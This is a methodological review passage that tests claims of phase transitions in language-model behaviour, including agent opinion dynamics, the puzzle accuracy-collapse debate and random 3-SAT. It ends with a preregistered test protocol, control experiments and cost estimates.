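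Even a well-measured exponent might be little help in understanding the language model, because the universality class depends mainly on how the agents are connected, which the experimenter chooses, and on whether the two states are equivalent. Coupling and bias are more useful for comparing models. De Marzo and colleagues measured both for GPT-5 mini and a Gemini 2.5 Flash model through their commercial interfaces. Given the balance between coupling and bias, a group could remain stuck on the opinion its members disfavour for about 60% of opinion pairs with Gemini and 30% with GPT-5 mini.

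## Sharp changes with prompt strength and task difficulty

An experimenter can also vary part of the prompt, such as the strength of a cue or the difficulty of a task. This works with any commercial model because it needs no control over temperature or parameter count, but one model answering one question has no obvious system size. A cue acts on the model as a field h acts on a single spin, whose average response, tanh(h), is S-shaped but smooth. For task difficulty, the natural system size is the number of steps in the solution, but experimenters usually vary difficulty by changing that same number.

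### Comparing outputs at neighbouring settings

In 2024, Arnold and colleagues proposed a way to search for sudden changes without choosing an order parameter. A model writes many short texts at each of a series of evenly spaced settings. For every point between two settings, the method pools the texts from the few settings to its left, does the same on its right, and measures the distance between the two distributions. A peak in the distance marks a possible transition. The measure they mostly use can be written as

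D = ½ × (sum over all texts x of (P_left(x) − P_right(x))² / (P_left(x) + P_right(x))).

D is 0 when the two distributions are the same and 1 when they have no text in common. If the only answers are "yes" and "no", and "yes" has a probability of 0.1 on the left and 0.9 on the right, D is 0.64. If those probabilities are 0.4 and 0.5, D is 0.01.

Their first test used the prompt "T is larger than 42. True or False?", where T is a whole number. Versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B trained to follow instructions or chat had a clear peak at 42, but the base models had none. When the prompt was only the number, the Pythia models had a peak between 2020 and 2021. This is probably because their tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, stores numbers just below 2021 as one token and numbers from 2021 up as two.

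The method is good at finding changes that nobody was looking for, but a peak is weak evidence of a phase transition. The correct answer to the first prompt changes at 42, so any system that answers correctly would produce the same peak. A smooth change also produces a peak. If the probability P of "yes" follows 1/(1 + exp(−x/w)), then for small steps D is proportional to P(1 − P)/w², which peaks at the midpoint for any width w. To indicate a phase transition, the peak would have to grow and narrow as some measure of system size increases. Arnold and colleagues use "phase transition" more loosely, for any sudden shift in behaviour.

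Calculating D exactly requires the probability of each text at the neighbouring settings, and many providers hide these probabilities. Arnold and colleagues suggest instead training a classifier to tell the two sets of texts apart. For one-word answers, counting how often each answer appears is enough, but random error makes the estimate of D positive even when nothing changes. With v possible answers and n samples on each side, the excess is about (v − 1)/(2n). For ten possible answers and 100 samples on each side, this is 0.045, more than four times the distance in the example with 0.4 and 0.5.

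### Deference to a false authority

A benchmark from April 2026 measured how readily seven open-weight models accept a false claim when the prompt attributes it to an authority, such as an invented Nobel Prize winner. Its author collected 2,520 measurements, an average of 360 per model, and fitted the probability of acceptance with

P = 1/(1 + exp(−b(k − k\*))),

where k is the strength of the authority and b is the steepness. The threshold k\* is the strength at which the model accepts the claim half the time. It was 2.11 for Llama 3.3 70B, the most resistant model, and 0.68 for Llama 4 Scout. The other five were between 1.41 and 1.79.

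The author first described the change as a ferromagnetic phase transition. A reader objected that this merely compared one S-curve with another. The author then withdrew the description, calling it a rhetorical analogy that involved no critical exponent or universality class.

The thresholds are still useful for comparing models. They don't follow parameter count. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, has a threshold of 1.71, well above that of the much larger Llama 4 Scout. The models' ranking is more meaningful than the threefold range in their thresholds, because the author chose the scale of authority and its steps may not be equal.

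The revised description still calls the change sharp, but another benchmark result suggests that it is mild. For a given question, the mutual information between the authority cue and acceptance was at most 0.058 bits. It would be 1 bit if acceptance jumped from 0% to 100% halfway along the cue scale. Acceptance rates of 36% for the weaker half of the cues and 64% for the stronger half would give about 0.058 bits.

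### Logical Phase Transitions

*Logical Phase Transitions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the most explicit claim of a phase transition as task difficulty increases. It reports that accuracy on logic problems stays stable up to a critical complexity and then collapses, and compares this to ice melting.

Their complexity score is the square root of the total points for a problem's logical operators and reasoning steps. "And" and "or" count for 1 point each, "not", "all" and "some" for 2, "if" for 3, and an exclusive "or" for 3.5. Each reasoning step adds 2 points. For example, one step that uses the rule "if Wynter has dense fur, she is either playful or soft, but not both" scores √(3 + 3.5 + 2) = 2.9.

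The researchers tested 16 models and sorted the problems into nine bins of increasing complexity. The possible answers were true, false and uncertain, so guessing gives an accuracy of about 1/3. They call a range of complexity a critical interval if accuracy drops sharply within it and stabilises afterwards, a definition that sets no minimum for the drop. The results for four of the models show how large the drops are:

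| Complexity bin | GPT-4.1 Nano | Qwen3-14B | Gemma 3 4B | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.950 | 1.000 | 0.917 | 0.953 |
| 2 | 0.809 | 0.946 | 0.727 | 0.863 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.823 | 0.600 | 0.873 |
| 4 | 0.593 | 0.841 | 0.575 | 0.779 |
| 5 | 0.514 | 0.790 | 0.555 | 0.718 |
| 6 | 0.384 | 0.701 | 0.418 | 0.596 |
| 7 | 0.411 | 0.455 | 0.360 | 0.481 |
| 8 | 0.377 | 0.320 | 0.314 | 0.473 |
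| 9 | 0.356 | 0.343 | 0.500 | 0.469 |
| Largest drop | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.12 |

GPT-4.1 Nano's accuracy falls from 0.95 to 0.36 over the nine bins, and the largest drop between adjacent bins is 0.19. A logistic curve that falls from 1 to 1/3, with its midpoint at bin 3.7 and a width parameter of 1.3 bins, passes within 0.05 of all nine values. Between the two bins with the largest drop, the curve falls by 0.13. If the 1,500 test problems were spread evenly over the bins, the standard error of such a drop would be about 0.05, so the observed drop exceeds the curve's by little more than one standard error. The largest of eight measured drops is also likely to be an overestimate.

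The largest drop among the 16 models, that of Qwen3-14B, is only a quarter of the scale. Some fluctuations are as big as the supposed transitions. Gemma 3 4B improves by 0.19 between the last two bins, and Qwen3-4B rises from 0.35 to 0.53 before falling to 0.23. Zhang and colleagues find two critical intervals for the Gemma models with 4 and 12 billion parameters but one for those with 1 and 27 billion. Noise could produce this pattern, and a gradual decline describes the table better than a phase transition does.

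The complexity scale also affects how steep the curve looks. Zhang and colleagues chose the weights by searching for the strongest correlation between complexity and accuracy. The correlation was −0.399 with the square root, −0.391 without it and −0.384 with a logarithm, so there is little reason to prefer one scale over another. But the choice changes the curve's shape, because the step from 2 to 3 on the square-root scale covers 5 points of the underlying total, while the step from 8 to 9 covers 17.

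They also report that fine-tuning and step-by-step prompting raised accuracy at nearly every level without moving the transition. But accuracy falls as complexity rises, so if the curve moves up, it drops to any given accuracy, say 60%, at a higher complexity. Whether the transition moved therefore depends on how one defines its position.

The score does measure difficulty. Among problems with 14 to 17 premises, accuracy fell from 78% to 50% as complexity rose, so the score captures more than length.

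### The independent-error baseline

Accuracy can fall steeply without any change in how a model works. If errors are independent and a single one makes the answer wrong, a task with n steps follows the exact-match formula, pⁿ, where p is now the accuracy per step. The accuracy reaches 90% at n = ln 0.9/ln p and 10% at n = ln 0.1/ln p. The ratio of these two lengths is

ln 0.1/ln 0.9 ≈ 22,

whatever p is. A fall from 90% to 10% over a 22-fold increase in length therefore needs no further explanation. Only a steeper fall does.

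The same fall can look abrupt when plotted against something other than the number of steps. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks, this takes at least 2^N − 1 moves. A 22-fold increase in moves therefore corresponds to only about 4.5 more disks.

Each additional disk roughly doubles the number of moves and so squares the accuracy. A model that makes one error per thousand moves solves the puzzle 88% of the time with seven disks, 77% with eight, 60% with nine, 36% with ten, 13% with eleven and 2% with twelve. One additional disk lowers an accuracy of A by A − A², which is at most 25 percentage points. Two disks can lower it by at most 47 points and three by at most 65. A larger drop indicates that errors are not independent or become more frequent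 in larger puzzles.

By contrast, mixing easy and hard tasks of the same length makes the curve flatter than pⁿ. A flat curve is therefore weak evidence that errors are independent.

### The accuracy collapse on puzzles

The best-known claim of an abrupt limit comes from *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025), which tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles of increasing size, with 25 samples per size. A program checked every move, and one illegal move made the answer wrong. Accuracy dropped to nearly zero beyond a certain size, which differed between models and puzzles. Near this point the models also began to write less reasoning, although they were mostly well below their token limit.

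Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the collapse was due to the design of the experiment. In one of the puzzles, River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river by boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, yet the models received zero for failing to solve it. In the Tower of Hanoi, a full list of moves, at about 10 tokens each, exceeds a 64,000-token limit at 13 disks. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models were very accurate, though he ran only a few trials.

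Lawsen was right that some River Crossing cases were unsolvable, and the revised Apple paper omits them, along with Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks. But output limits can't explain most of the remaining failures. The models began to fail at Hanoi puzzles with seven or eight disks, which need 127 or 255 moves. In River Crossing, they mostly began to fail at three pairs, which need only 11 moves. Lawsen acknowledges that the failures come before the limit and suggests that models cut long answers short.

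*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested this by having Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time. Each answer was short, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks, which is evidence against output length as the only cause. Accumulating errors could still be a cause, because dividing the task leaves the total number of moves unchanged.

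For River Crossing, they tested only solvable cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs and a four-person boat, and did worst with four or five pairs and a three-person boat. The number of pairs therefore has no critical value beyond which the model fails, and is a poor control parameter for this puzzle.

### Whether the collapse is steeper than the baseline

Shojaee and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi is 18.2% with eight disks and collapses with nine. If errors on each move were independent, accuracy would fall to 3.3% with nine disks, and the probability of no success in 25 attempts would be 43%. This last step of the collapse therefore needs no special explanation.

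With extended reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy was almost perfect at five disks and close to zero at eight. This decline is steeper than the baseline of independent errors, under which 90% accuracy at five disks would fall only to 42% at eight.

The position of the first error is also evidence against a constant error rate. In puzzles with eight disks, the first error typically occurred around move 40 or 50, which suggests an error rate of about 2% per move. At that rate, a model would solve the five-disk puzzle only about half the time. Errors must therefore be more frequent in the larger puzzle, even among its early moves. Recording the first error at each puzzle size is more informative than recording accuracy alone, and it requires only the text of the answers.

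Shojaee and colleagues argue that random sampling isn't the main cause, because DeepSeek-R1 also collapsed at temperature zero. However, their Tower of Hanoi has only one puzzle for each number of disks, so temperature zero turns even a gradual decline into a step, as it does with a yes-or-no answer. At temperature zero, the model failed with eight disks, where its accuracy with sampling was 18.2%, and with four blocks in another puzzle, where it was 44.1%. These failures are unsurprising, because the model usually failed with sampling too.

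A smooth formula can account for the steeper fall. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, assume that small errors in attention add up over the text until the model chooses a wrong token. They represent the accumulated error as a list of q numbers, each drawn from a bell curve whose width grows in proportion to the task length c. The answer is wrong if the sum of their squares exceeds a threshold. For q = 2, the accuracy is

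1 − exp(−1/(rc²)),

where r measures the noise. The fall from 90% to 10% then takes a 4.7-fold increase in length, the square root of 22, and with q = 4 it takes only a 2.7-fold increase. In the Tower of Hanoi, these are 2.2 and 1.4 additional disks. If Claude's accuracy was 90% at five disks, the formula with q = 2 gives 3% at eight, close to the observed collapse. There is still no critical length. For very long tasks, the accuracy falls as a power of c, one more power law without a critical point.

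Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks, with about 200,000 prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. For the Tower of Hanoi, they always used ten disks and varied how many of the first moves the model had to list, which separates the effect of answer length from that of puzzle size. They also gave the model a simple rule for finding each move. Accuracy still fell as answers got longer, and the formula fitted well, whereas pⁿ generally did not fit their data.

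The formula failed completely only for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. It did fit when the prompt prescribed an algorithm, so without one the model may use different methods for numbers of different lengths. The good fits are stronger evidence for a smooth decline than for this mechanism, because the formula has two adjustable numbers for each model and task. A version in which the width of the bell curves grows as √c instead of c fitted about as well.

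Errors can also cause further errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls this self-conditioning, and estimates that something similar occurred in 20% to 48% of agents' failures on three benchmarks. Under the puzzles' strict scoring, however, only the first error in the final list of moves matters, so self-conditioning can steepen the accuracy curve only if it begins in the reasoning before the answer.

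*LEAD* (2026) describes a condition that could test whether accumulated text is responsible. The model has the best strategy but receives only the current state of the puzzle. It makes one move, and a new request starts from the resulting state. If errors build up as the text accumulates, removing the earlier text should bring the curve back towards pⁿ. If the curve remains steeper than pⁿ, each move must be harder in larger puzzles.

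### Results for newer models

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of experiment in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, using nine puzzles and models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. They report abrupt declines, often of more than 50%, and define the collapse threshold as the point where accuracy falls most steeply. Every smooth falling curve has such a point, so this definition gives a threshold whether or not there is a transition. For example, if errors in the Tower of Hanoi are independent, the steepest fall is where accuracy is 1/e, or about 37%.

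The steepness of the decline can't distinguish genuine reasoning from pattern matching, although they also expect reasoning to produce a gradual decline and pattern matching an abrupt one. Their paper gives the formula pⁿ for several of the puzzles and notes that it leads to a sharp collapse. A program that follows the right algorithm but makes an occasional random error would fail in the same way.

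*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) provides numbers for two other models from 2026, Sol 5.6 and Opus 4.8, on a task with adjustable depth:

| Depth | Sol 5.6, no tools | Opus 4.8, no tools | Sol 5.6, with tools | Opus 4.8, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | | |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 49 of 50 |

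If depth is proportional to the number of steps, independent errors explain the results for Opus 4.8. An accuracy of 60% at depth 15 predicts 1.3% at depth 127, and the model got 3%. Sol 5.6's accuracy may fall more steeply than independent errors would predict. If its errors were independent, 3% at depth 127 would imply 66% at depth 15, and a model with that accuracy would get ten out of ten only 1.6% of the time. But the 3% is uncertain, and a true value of 8% would raise this probability to about 5%.

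The paper acknowledges that its data can't show where accuracy fell or how abruptly, because it tested no depths between 15 and 127. Testing depths of 30 and 60 would help most. The results with tools show that the models can solve the deeper problems when they don't have to do all the computation in text, so the low scores measure how reliably a model carries out many steps by itself. Lawsen's program for the Tower of Hanoi also suggests this.

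### A real transition in the problems

The difficulty of random 3-SAT involves a phase transition. A 3-SAT formula has V true-or-false variables and M clauses. Each clause contains three variables, any of which may be negated, and is satisfied if at least one of the three has the right value. The task is to decide whether some assignment of values satisfies all the clauses. The control parameter is the ratio M/V, and the system size is V.

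The ratio matters because each clause rules out one of the eight possible combinations of values for its three variables, so a random formula has on average 2^V × (7/8)^M satisfying assignments. This average falls below 1 at M/V = ln 2/ln(8/7) = 5.19, so large formulas beyond that ratio almost never have a solution. The actual threshold is lower, because a few formulas with very many solutions raise the average. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (2025) gives it as about 4.267. The share of satisfiable formulas drops from nearly 1 to nearly 0 around this ratio, and the drop becomes sharper as V increases.

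Formulas near the threshold are also the hardest to solve. In *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026), which tested formulas with 75 variables, the conventional program MiniSat needed the most branching decisions near the threshold.

The transition is a property of the formulas, so a language model's accuracy can show it even if the model does no reasoning. If a model always answers "satisfiable", its accuracy equals the share of satisfiable formulas. Plotted against M/V, that share is a step that sharpens as V grows and passes a test for finite-size scaling. A model that only counts clauses, answering "satisfiable" when M/V is below 4.267 and "unsatisfiable" when it is above, is almost always right except near the threshold, where it is right about half the time. Its accuracy would dip where the problems are hardest, as one would expect from a model that tries to solve them.

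Experimenters can remove both effects by using equal numbers of satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas at every ratio. Both of these models then score 50% at every ratio. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* includes a related check that uses unsatisfiable formulas at low ratios, where guessing from the ratio gives the wrong answer. For satisfiable formulas, experimenters can also require the model to give an assignment, which a program can verify clause by clause. If the model itself had a transition, the share of formulas solved would then change more sharply as V grows, and more steeply than would be expected from errors accumulating over more variables and clauses.

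## A test protocol and the criteria for its verdict

A test of a claimed transition starts with a prediction that can fail. Groups of agents are a convenient example because an experimenter can vary their size without changing the model. The same procedure works for generated text, with text length in place of group size.

### Writing the claim as an equation

Suppose someone claims that agents who see one another's opinions have a continuous transition of the Curie-Weiss type. Their responses follow the tanh formula with majority force β, and replacing a share q of all choices with coin tosses lowers the slope of the average response at m = 0 (an even split) from β to

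b = β(1 − q).

This slope is the control parameter, and the number of agents, N, is the system size. The claim becomes:

χ = N⟨m²⟩ grows as N^x at b = 1, with x between 0.45 and 0.55 for N from 10 to 1,000.

Independent agents would give x = 0, and groups that always settle at one of two fixed values of m would give x = 1. In theory x is ½, but small groups deviate slightly. An exact calculation for the magnet gives 0.51 over these sizes.

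Coin tosses can only lower the slope, so the test needs a model with β above 1. If β changes with group size, as GPT-4o's did, the experimenter has to set q separately for each size to keep b from changing with N.

### Registering the analysis

Preregistration means committing publicly to the hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting data. It became common in psychology after many published results failed to replicate. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that experiments on language models need it even more, because trying another prompt or model takes seconds and leaves no trace in the published paper. To demonstrate this, Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on a later estimate, varying the model, the system prompt and the treatment of outliers, among other things. The measured effect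 ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, so a researcher who reported only a few versions could have supported a conclusion in either direction.

Vaccaro's template covers the exact model versions, the full prompts, the sampling settings, the rules for excluding answers, and how many prompts and models the researchers tried beforehand. For a transition test, researchers should add the group sizes, the predicted exponent, the competing formulas and the details of the fit. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that the papers often leave out details needed to reproduce their fits. Its checklist includes the fitted formula, the range of model sizes and the starting values of the fitting algorithm.

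The plan should also specify how to score unreadable replies. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026), a study of how to route questions between models, counts them as wrong and calls this the conservative choice. That is reasonable for comparing accuracy, but it can create a threshold if long prompts cause more formatting errors. An experiment on transitions should count unreadable replies separately and report their share at every size. The same study fixes three prompt wordings in advance and requires its conclusions to hold when it resamples both questions and wordings, which is good practice.

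A third party should record the date on which the plan is frozen. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) reports the time its plan was frozen on 26 October 2026, to the second, and a hash, which is a short code computed from the file. Anyone who receives a copy of the plan can check it against the hash. But the time is recorded only in a private repository, as the paper points out, so the hash doesn't prove that the plan existed before the data. Public registries such as OSF Registries and AsPredicted solve this problem.

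Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, see little benefit in registration when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro rightly replies that the low cost is what makes an unreported search so easy. But it also makes it easy to run the whole experiment before registering it, and readers must trust the researchers' declaration that they have not begun collecting data. Researchers can avoid this problem by registering predictions about a model that its provider has not yet released. The wait would usually be short because new models come out so often.

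### Negative and positive controls

The negative control removes the interaction and keeps everything else. Agents receive prompts of the same length and format, but the program picks each listed opinion at random with equal odds, so the list contains no information about the group. If χ still grows with N, the growth comes from something other than mutual influence.

The positive control replaces the language model with a simple program that answers according to the tanh formula. Its answers go through the same parsing, fitting and scoring as the language model's, with the same number of samples and a realistic share of unreadable replies. Repeating this a few hundred times shows how often the analysis would detect a transition that exists. If it detects the transition only half the time, a negative result on a language model is weak evidence that the model has no transition.

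Itkin used a positive control of this kind before studying language models. He applied data collapse to the Minority Game, a standard model in which agents try to be on the less popular side, and recovered the known critical value to within 13%. He therefore disregards differences smaller than about 15% in later results. This is useful because the error bars of a fit don't include the method's own errors.

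### Holding out a provider

Models from one provider can share training data and methods, so an effect found in three of them may be specific to that provider. The researchers should hold out one provider, choose the prompts, sizes and fitting method using the other providers' models, then run the finished analysis once on the held-out provider's models.

Itkin similarly tested three predictions about how the error of his simplified simulations depends on the number of agents. He used 13 sets of answers from models by five companies, and all three predictions held in 12 of them. The exception was the set from GPT-4o mini, the smallest model. A further prediction, about agents that each misperceive the group independently, held for some models and failed for others. A result can therefore replicate in part, and the plan should specify which parts the claim depends on.

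A retest of someone else's result should also try the original sizes before larger ones. Rifaki did this for the Schelling model, whose earlier Ising-like exponents came from grids with sides of up to 60. On the same range of sizes, the susceptibility exponent was −0.22 (95% interval −1.30 to 0.22), compared with the Ising value of 1.75. The disagreement must therefore be due at least partly to chance or a difference in procedure, not to the larger grids alone.

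### The criteria

| Criterion | Error it guards against | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The susceptibility grows with system size, and by more than in the null models | taking a steep S-curve or a majority vote for a transition | necessary |
| Binder curves for different sizes cross at a point that settles down | taking a drifting midpoint for a critical point | supportive |
| Curves collapse with fewer free parameters than curves | a collapse produced by fitting each curve separately | supportive |
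| The exponent stays the same without the smallest size | taking an effective exponent for a critical one | necessary for any claim about an exponent |
| The result survives other scores, wordings and settings | jumps caused by scoring, formatting or sampling cut-offs | necessary |
| The growth disappears when the interaction does | taking a shared preference for mutual influence | necessary |
| The result replicates on the held-out provider | a peculiarity of one provider, or a lucky choice of model | necessary for claims about language models in general |

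The registered plan needs a pass mark for each criterion. For the exponent, it is reasonable to require that leaving out the smallest size keeps the estimate in the predicted range and changes it by no more than random error would explain. For the first criterion, the lower end of the exponent's 95% interval should lie above the value from the negative control.

The wording criterion is hard to meet for groups of agents. De Nobili reports from preliminary experiments that changing the prompt can dramatically alter how much an agent follows its neighbours rather than its own preference. If the growth appears with only one wording in ten, the claim should be limited to that wording.

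Evidence for the interaction should come from an intervention, such as adding a tally to the prompt, as Itkin did, or from a regression that separates coupling from bias. A good fit to a formula for interacting agents is not enough.

The plan should also specify how many models have to pass. If six models each have an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 26% chance that at least one will.

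The two supportive criteria can be met without a transition, and they can fail at a real one. At a BKT transition, for example, Binder curves may merge instead of crossing, and a power-law data collapse is the wrong test.

### A magnet and a biased crowd under the same criteria

Two artificial groups show how the criteria work. In the first, agents follow the tanh formula at the critical point, b = 1. In the second, agents ignore one another and choose a favourite word 55% of the time. Half of the runs swap the labels, and the analysis pools all runs. The table gives exact averages, which a simulation would approach with enough runs.

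| Group size | Magnet: χ | Magnet: Binder cumulant | Biased crowd: χ | Biased crowd: Binder cumulant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.5 | 0.39 | 1.1 | 0.08 |
| 30 | 6.2 | 0.34 | 1.3 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 11.4 | 0.31 | 2.0 | 0.18 |
| 300 | 20.0 | 0.29 | 4.0 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 36.8 | 0.28 | 11.0 | 0.55 |

A straight-line fit on logarithmic axes gives an exponent of 0.51 for the magnet and 0.50 for the biased crowd. Both are in the predicted range, and the crowd's is closer to ½. With 1,000 runs per size, the random error of each exponent would be only about 0.01, so the error bars would not reveal a problem.

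Dropping the smallest groups from the fit distinguishes the magnet from the crowd. Without the groups of 10, the magnet's exponent is still 0.51, while the crowd's rises to 0.61. Without the groups of 30 as well, the magnet's exponent stays at 0.51 and the crowd's reaches 0.74. The crowd's exponent keeps rising because its susceptibility is 0.99 + 0.01N, and it approaches 1 as the groups become very large.

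The Binder curves differ too. The magnet's curves for 10 and 100 agents cross at b ≈ 1.07, and those for 100 and 1,000 cross at 1.01, close to the true value of 1. The crowd's curves also cross if one varies its preference instead of b, first where agents choose the favourite word 53% of the time and then at 50.5%. This crossing moves towards the point where the preference vanishes. Its height falls from 0.07 to 0.007, whereas the height of the magnet's crossing approaches 0.27 as the groups grow.

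The crowd passes the collapse test. For small μ, χ is close to 1 + (μ√N)², where μ is the crowd's average opinion in an unswapped run. The curves for all five sizes therefore fall onto one another when plotted against μ√N, with the same midpoint and exponent for every size. Because the crowd can pass this test, collapse is only supporting evidence.

Removing the interaction distinguishes the magnet from the crowd. When agents no longer see the group, the magnet's χ drops to 1 at every size, while the crowd's χ doesn't change because its agents were not responding to the group. Analysing the two label assignments separately also identifies the crowd, because N times the variance of m within each assignment is 0.99 at every size.

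### Five verdicts

- **Transition supported:** the result passes every necessary criterion over the tested range.
- **Crossover:** the change is real, but the susceptibility and the width of the change level off as the system grows.
- **Practical threshold:** performance falls below a useful level at a reproducible point, without evidence of a singularity. The point depends on the chosen level, such as unanimity within ten rounds, so both should appear in the result.
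- **Measurement artefact:** the change disappears under another score, wording or setting, or the growth remains after the interaction is gone.
- **Undecided:** growth and levelling off fit the data about equally well.

It makes sense to check for artefacts first, because the other verdicts depend on a sound measurement. The biased crowd is an artefact by this definition. A practical threshold can accompany a crossover and may be the more useful result for someone choosing a group size.

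Undecided results will be common because large systems take a lot of compute to test. For example, the susceptibility of a magnet with b = 0.9, which is 10% below the critical point, is 3.0 with 10 spins, 6.6 with 100 and 9.3 with 1,000, and never exceeds 10. Someone who stopped at 100 spins would measure an exponent of 0.34 and couldn't tell whether the growth would continue.

*More crime in cities?* (2020) provides a rule for choosing between two formulas. It tests whether crime grows in proportion to population or as some other power of it. It compares the two formulas by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which measures how badly a formula fits and adds a penalty for each free parameter. The study accepts the proportional formula if its BIC is lower, and the other formula if its BIC is lower by more than 6. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. For formulas with equally many parameters,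 a difference of 6 means that the data are about 20 times as probable under the formula with the lower BIC.

For transitions, the inconclusive band should extend 6 in both directions, because a claim of levelling off needs as much evidence as a claim of growth. The two formulas, each with two parameters, could be a power law, AN^x, and a curve that levels off, AN/(N + B).

The comparison also depends on assumptions about random variation. *Is this scaling nonlinear?* (2016) applied the BIC to 15 datasets on cities and found that the conclusions changed dramatically with the assumed statistical model. The registered plan should therefore state how the errors vary with N and whether they include differences between wordings. (A related question is whether a set of values, such as the sizes of cities, is itself distributed as a power law. The standard reference for that problem is *Power-law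 distributions in empirical data* (2007).)

### A design with 198,000 calls

The first thing to measure is how a single agent responds to a list of opinions. Consider the following design:

- six models, three from OpenAI and three from Anthropic, with Anthropic held out
- lists of 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 other agents
- eleven majority levels, from m = −1 to m = +1 in steps of 0.2
- three wordings and two label assignments
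- 100 samples of each combination, each with the list in a new random order

This makes 6 × 5 × 11 × 3 × 2 × 100 = 198,000 calls, or 33,000 per model.

If β is 1.9, the value Itkin found for DeepSeek, then fitting the tanh formula to all eleven levels with 100 samples per combination estimates β with an error of 0.11 for each wording and label assignment. Pooling the six combinations reduces the error to 0.04. If every group size uses the same wordings, and each wording shifts β equally at all sizes, the design can measure a trend in β to within 0.03 per tenfold increase in group size, which is enough to tell a constant β from one that falls slowly.

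The design is much worse for models that follow small majorities. At β = 7, roughly GPT-4o's value, nearly all answers agree with the majority once m reaches 0.4, so most levels carry no information. The error for one wording and label assignment is then 0.67. Such models need more levels between −0.2 and +0.2, which only the longer lists allow.

Wording is the largest source of error. If β varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 0.3, three wordings give a 95% interval of about ±0.75 for the mean β across wordings, however many samples each wording gets. Ten wordings with 30 samples each narrow the interval to about ±0.21. This design is better than three wordings with 100 samples each because it uses the same number of calls and has the same pooled sampling error.

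The average prompt has 1,500 tokens, with about 5 per list entry and 60 for the instructions. The table is based on 10 tokens for the answer itself and on the prices in OpenAI's *Pricing*, OpenAI's separate rate for GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's current price list.

| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | Cost of 33,000 calls, no reasoning | Cost with 500 reasoning tokens per call |
|---|---|---|---|
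| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | not available | $1,337 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | not available | $1,069 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $102 | $267 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $102 | $267 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 | $10 | $30 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $5 | $13 |

If the last four models answer without reasoning, the total is about $2,630. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* list batch processing at half the standard price, which would reduce the total to about $1,310. The 500 reasoning tokens are a guess, and a model that counts 1,000 list entries one by one would use many more. Prices also change quickly. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, that model costs a fifth less than its predecessor.

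### A cheaper version in stages

Astra and Fable account for more than 90% of the cost. Without them, the remaining 132,000 calls cost $220, or $110 if sent in batches. Testing in stages saves more, because some models will turn out to be unsuitable and can be dropped early. Vaccaro's template allows this if the plan sets the rule for continuing in advance.

**Stage 1** tests only the three OpenAI models, so that the held-out provider stays untested. Each model sees three list lengths (10, 100 and 1,000), five majority levels (0, ±0.2 and ±0.6), three wordings and two label assignments, with 20 samples of each combination. The 5,400 calls cost about $88 in total, or $8 without Astra. If β is 1.9, the error in its estimate is about 0.16 at each list length. A model continues past this stage only if the 95% interval for β lies above 1 at every length.

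**Stage 2** runs the full set of conditions on the models that passed. **Stage 3** repeats it on Anthropic's models without changing the analysis.

**Stage 4** runs real groups. Simulating groups from the measured responses takes less compute, but it shows only what the response table implies. If the table follows the tanh formula, the simulated groups will have a transition even if real groups do not. Real groups can differ, for instance because agents react to the order of the list or to particular names.

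Twenty groups of 100 agents, with about 20 choices per agent, require 40,000 calls. This costs about $2.50 on Claude Haiku 5.5 and $49 on GPT-6 Sol. For a model with β = 1.9 and enough coin tosses to make b = 1, χ should be between 6 and 7, compared with 1 for independent agents. Twenty groups are enough to measure χ to within about 24%, which easily distinguishes the two values.

Groups of 1,000 agents cost much more, about $200 on Haiku and $4,100 on Sol, and batch processing is impractical because each choice depends on the ones before it. With 20 groups each of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents, the exponent x has an error of about 0.07, which is small enough to distinguish ½ from 0 and from 1. Confirming the predicted range of 0.45 to 0.55 would take roughly ten times as many groups.
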